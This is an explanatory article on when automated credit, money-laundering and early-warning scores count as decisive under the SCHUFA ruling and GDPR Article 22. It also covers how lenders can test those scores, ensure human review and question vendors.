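Alder refuses all 2,000 low scorers, and Birch refuses 1,180 of them (59%). The lender should measure how often outcomes follow the score for low scorers separately, because the overall rate can hide the fact that a low score decides the outcome. If a lender refused every low scorer and also refused half of the 8,000 others because they couldn't afford the loan, outcomes would match the score only 60% of the time. Yet nobody with a low score would get a loan, which was the pattern that mattered to the CJEU.

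Birch's 59% doesn't yet show how much the score matters, because people with low scores often have low incomes too. Applicants just above and just below 90 are much alike in other ways, so Birch can compare 300 applicants from just above with 300 from just below. If underwriters refuse 30% of those just above and 44% of those just below, the gap is too large to be chance, and 90 is working as a cut-off somewhere in Birch's process.

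**Whether staff have other information.** Alder asks for payslips only from applicants who pass the cut-off, so its staff have no basis for a different view of the rest. Birch's underwriters see payslips, bank statements and the bank's internal rating. If the bureau score is one of the rating's main inputs, though, a low rating adds little evidence beyond the low score.

Birch gives senior underwriters 200 of the low-scoring files with the score and rating hidden, and they would approve 90. Birch had approved 82 of those 90. The other eight had all applied for its store card, for which software declines every applicant who scores below 90 before an underwriter sees the file. These automatic declines explain the gap at the cut-off.

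The score is therefore decisive for all of Alder's loans and for Birch's store card, but probably not for Birch's other loans. Birch would have missed this if it had relied on its credit policy, which describes the score as one factor among several. A lender should run the check separately for each product and repeat it when the score or the staff change.

No court has set a percentage above which a score counts as decisive. The phrase "almost all cases" in SCHUFA describes the facts of that case, and TeamBank's score counted as decisive even though the bank also considered other factors. A lender that refuses 85% of low scorers, with a clear jump in refusals at the cut-off, would be wise to assume that the score is decisive.

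### Three scores and where a person can still correct them

| Score | Decisions it feeds | Where a person can still correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau credit score | Loans and their price, phone contracts, tenancies, paying by invoice | At the firm using the score, before it answers the customer; afterwards, by correcting the bureau's file and asking the firm to reconsider |
| Money-laundering risk rating | Opening or closing an account, how many documents the bank demands, how closely it monitors payments | In compliance, before the rating changes how the bank treats the customer |
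| Early-warning score | Credit limits, renewals, demands for collateral, how often the bank reviews the loan | With the account manager, before the bank acts on the warning |

SCHUFA processes about 320,000 inquiries a day, so its staff cannot look at each score before it goes out. Someone at the firm that uses the score has to catch errors. But if an underwriter spots someone else's debt in an applicant's file and simply approves the loan anyway, the next lender will see the same debt. The underwriter should also tell the applicant what is wrong, so that the bureau can correct it for all lenders.

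**Money-laundering ratings** usually combine facts about a customer, such as country, occupation and use of cash, with their payment history. Customers seldom learn their rating, so appeals will correct few mistakes. A high rating can also sustain itself. Suppose a bank flags international transfers above €10,000 for most customers but above €2,000 for high-risk ones. A translator who is paid from abroad and wrongly rated high-risk triggers six alerts a year instead of none. Analysts close all six as harmless, but her rating stays high if the model counts alerts. The bank can prevent this by leaving harmless alerts out of the rating.

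A person should confirm a high risk rating before a bank closes an account or refuses to open one. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, will require meaningful human intervention in those decisions and when a bank uses automated output to increase or reduce its checks on a customer.

**Early-warning scores** identify existing borrowers who may soon get into difficulty. Suppose a wholesaler pays its suppliers late for two months because its new accounting software has failed. The bank's model raises its estimate of the firm's chance of default from 2% to 11%, and the bank automatically halves the firm's €80,000 overdraft. The account manager could have discovered the software problem with one phone call. The wholesaler can't buy stock for Christmas and defaults in February. The bank will record this as a correct prediction, even though cutting the overdraft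 helped cause the default.

To find out how often this happens, the bank could take no automatic action against a random tenth of flagged borrowers with small limits. If 11% of them default, compared with 16% of those whose limits it cut, the cuts are doing harm. The bank has to run this as a deliberate test and cap the money at risk.

A company can't invoke Article 22, because the GDPR protects only people (including sole traders), so the wholesaler depends on the bank's own procedures. For individuals in Germany, a bank can't rely on the new authorisation in section 37a to make automated decisions if its model uses payments into and out of the borrower's account, as early-warning models often do. The bank could probably still use the contract or consent exception, because the CJEU held in SCHUFA that member states may not add their own conditions to consent, contract or legitimate interests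 as grounds for using data.

### Responsibility for a score the bank bought

The lender chose the score, set the cut-off and holds the rest of the applicant's file. A bureau employee can delete a debt that belongs to somebody else, but only the lender can approve the loan, so a lender that refers every complaint to the bureau hasn't offered human review. The SCHUFA ruling gave bureaus their own duties without reducing those of lenders. In the United States, too, a lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal even if another firm produced the score.

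To meet these duties, the lender needs to learn several things from the vendor before it relies on the score:

- the event the score predicts and over what period, since "90 days late within a year" is different from "never repays"
- whose records the vendor used to build it, and from which years
- what data goes in, how quickly corrections reach the score, and how the model treats someone with hardly any credit history
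- how well it predicts for applicants like the lender's own, because a score that works on mortgages may do badly on store cards
- which factors lowered a particular applicant's score, in a form that the lender can use in a letter
- which version produced each score.

The last item matters because vendors change their models. SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 and plans to retire the old one completely by the end of 2028, dpa-AFX reports. Until then, two lenders may use different SCHUFA scores to assess the same person.

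A contract that requires notice of changes is useful only if the notice leaves the lender time to test the new version. The lender should score several thousand past applicants with both versions and compare individual results as well as totals. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants fall below the cut-off under each version, but 450 of those who fail under the new version would have passed under the old one. The refusal rate stays at 20%, so the lender's usual monitoring will show nothing unusual. The lender should read some of those 450 files before switching, and ask the vendor for an explanation if the new refusals make no sense.

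### How much a vendor may keep secret

Vendors have real reasons to keep their scoring formulas secret. SCHUFA argued that it would lose an advantage built on decades of statistical analysis if it revealed its weights. Some applicants could also exploit a published formula, for example by opening accounts they don't need. But many ways to improve a score, such as paying bills on time, are things lenders want borrowers to do.

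The Wiesbaden court set a workable rule for what SCHUFA must disclose. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA may withhold its exact coefficients, the interactions between factors and the make-up of its comparison groups, but it must disclose which of the applicant's characteristics drove the score and why they help to predict repayment. SCHUFA had weakened its case in April 2025 by announcing a new score with twelve criteria and published points, whereas the old one drew on more than 250 possible factors. The judges then saw no plausible reason to withhold an explanation of the old score.

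A lender needs more information about a risk score than an applicant does, because it has to judge whether the score works across thousands of people, but it rarely needs the formula. It can ask the vendor to score 500 invented applicants, then vary one fact at a time and see how the scores change. If adding a second address lowers the score as much as a missed payment does, the lender has found something to question without seeing the formula. For a high-impact use, an independent expert bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine the model and report only the conclusions.

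If a vendor won't allow even test queries, the lender can't check the score or properly answer a customer who disputes it. The lender might still use the score as a minor input that underwriters can disregard, but it shouldn't refuse anyone because of it.
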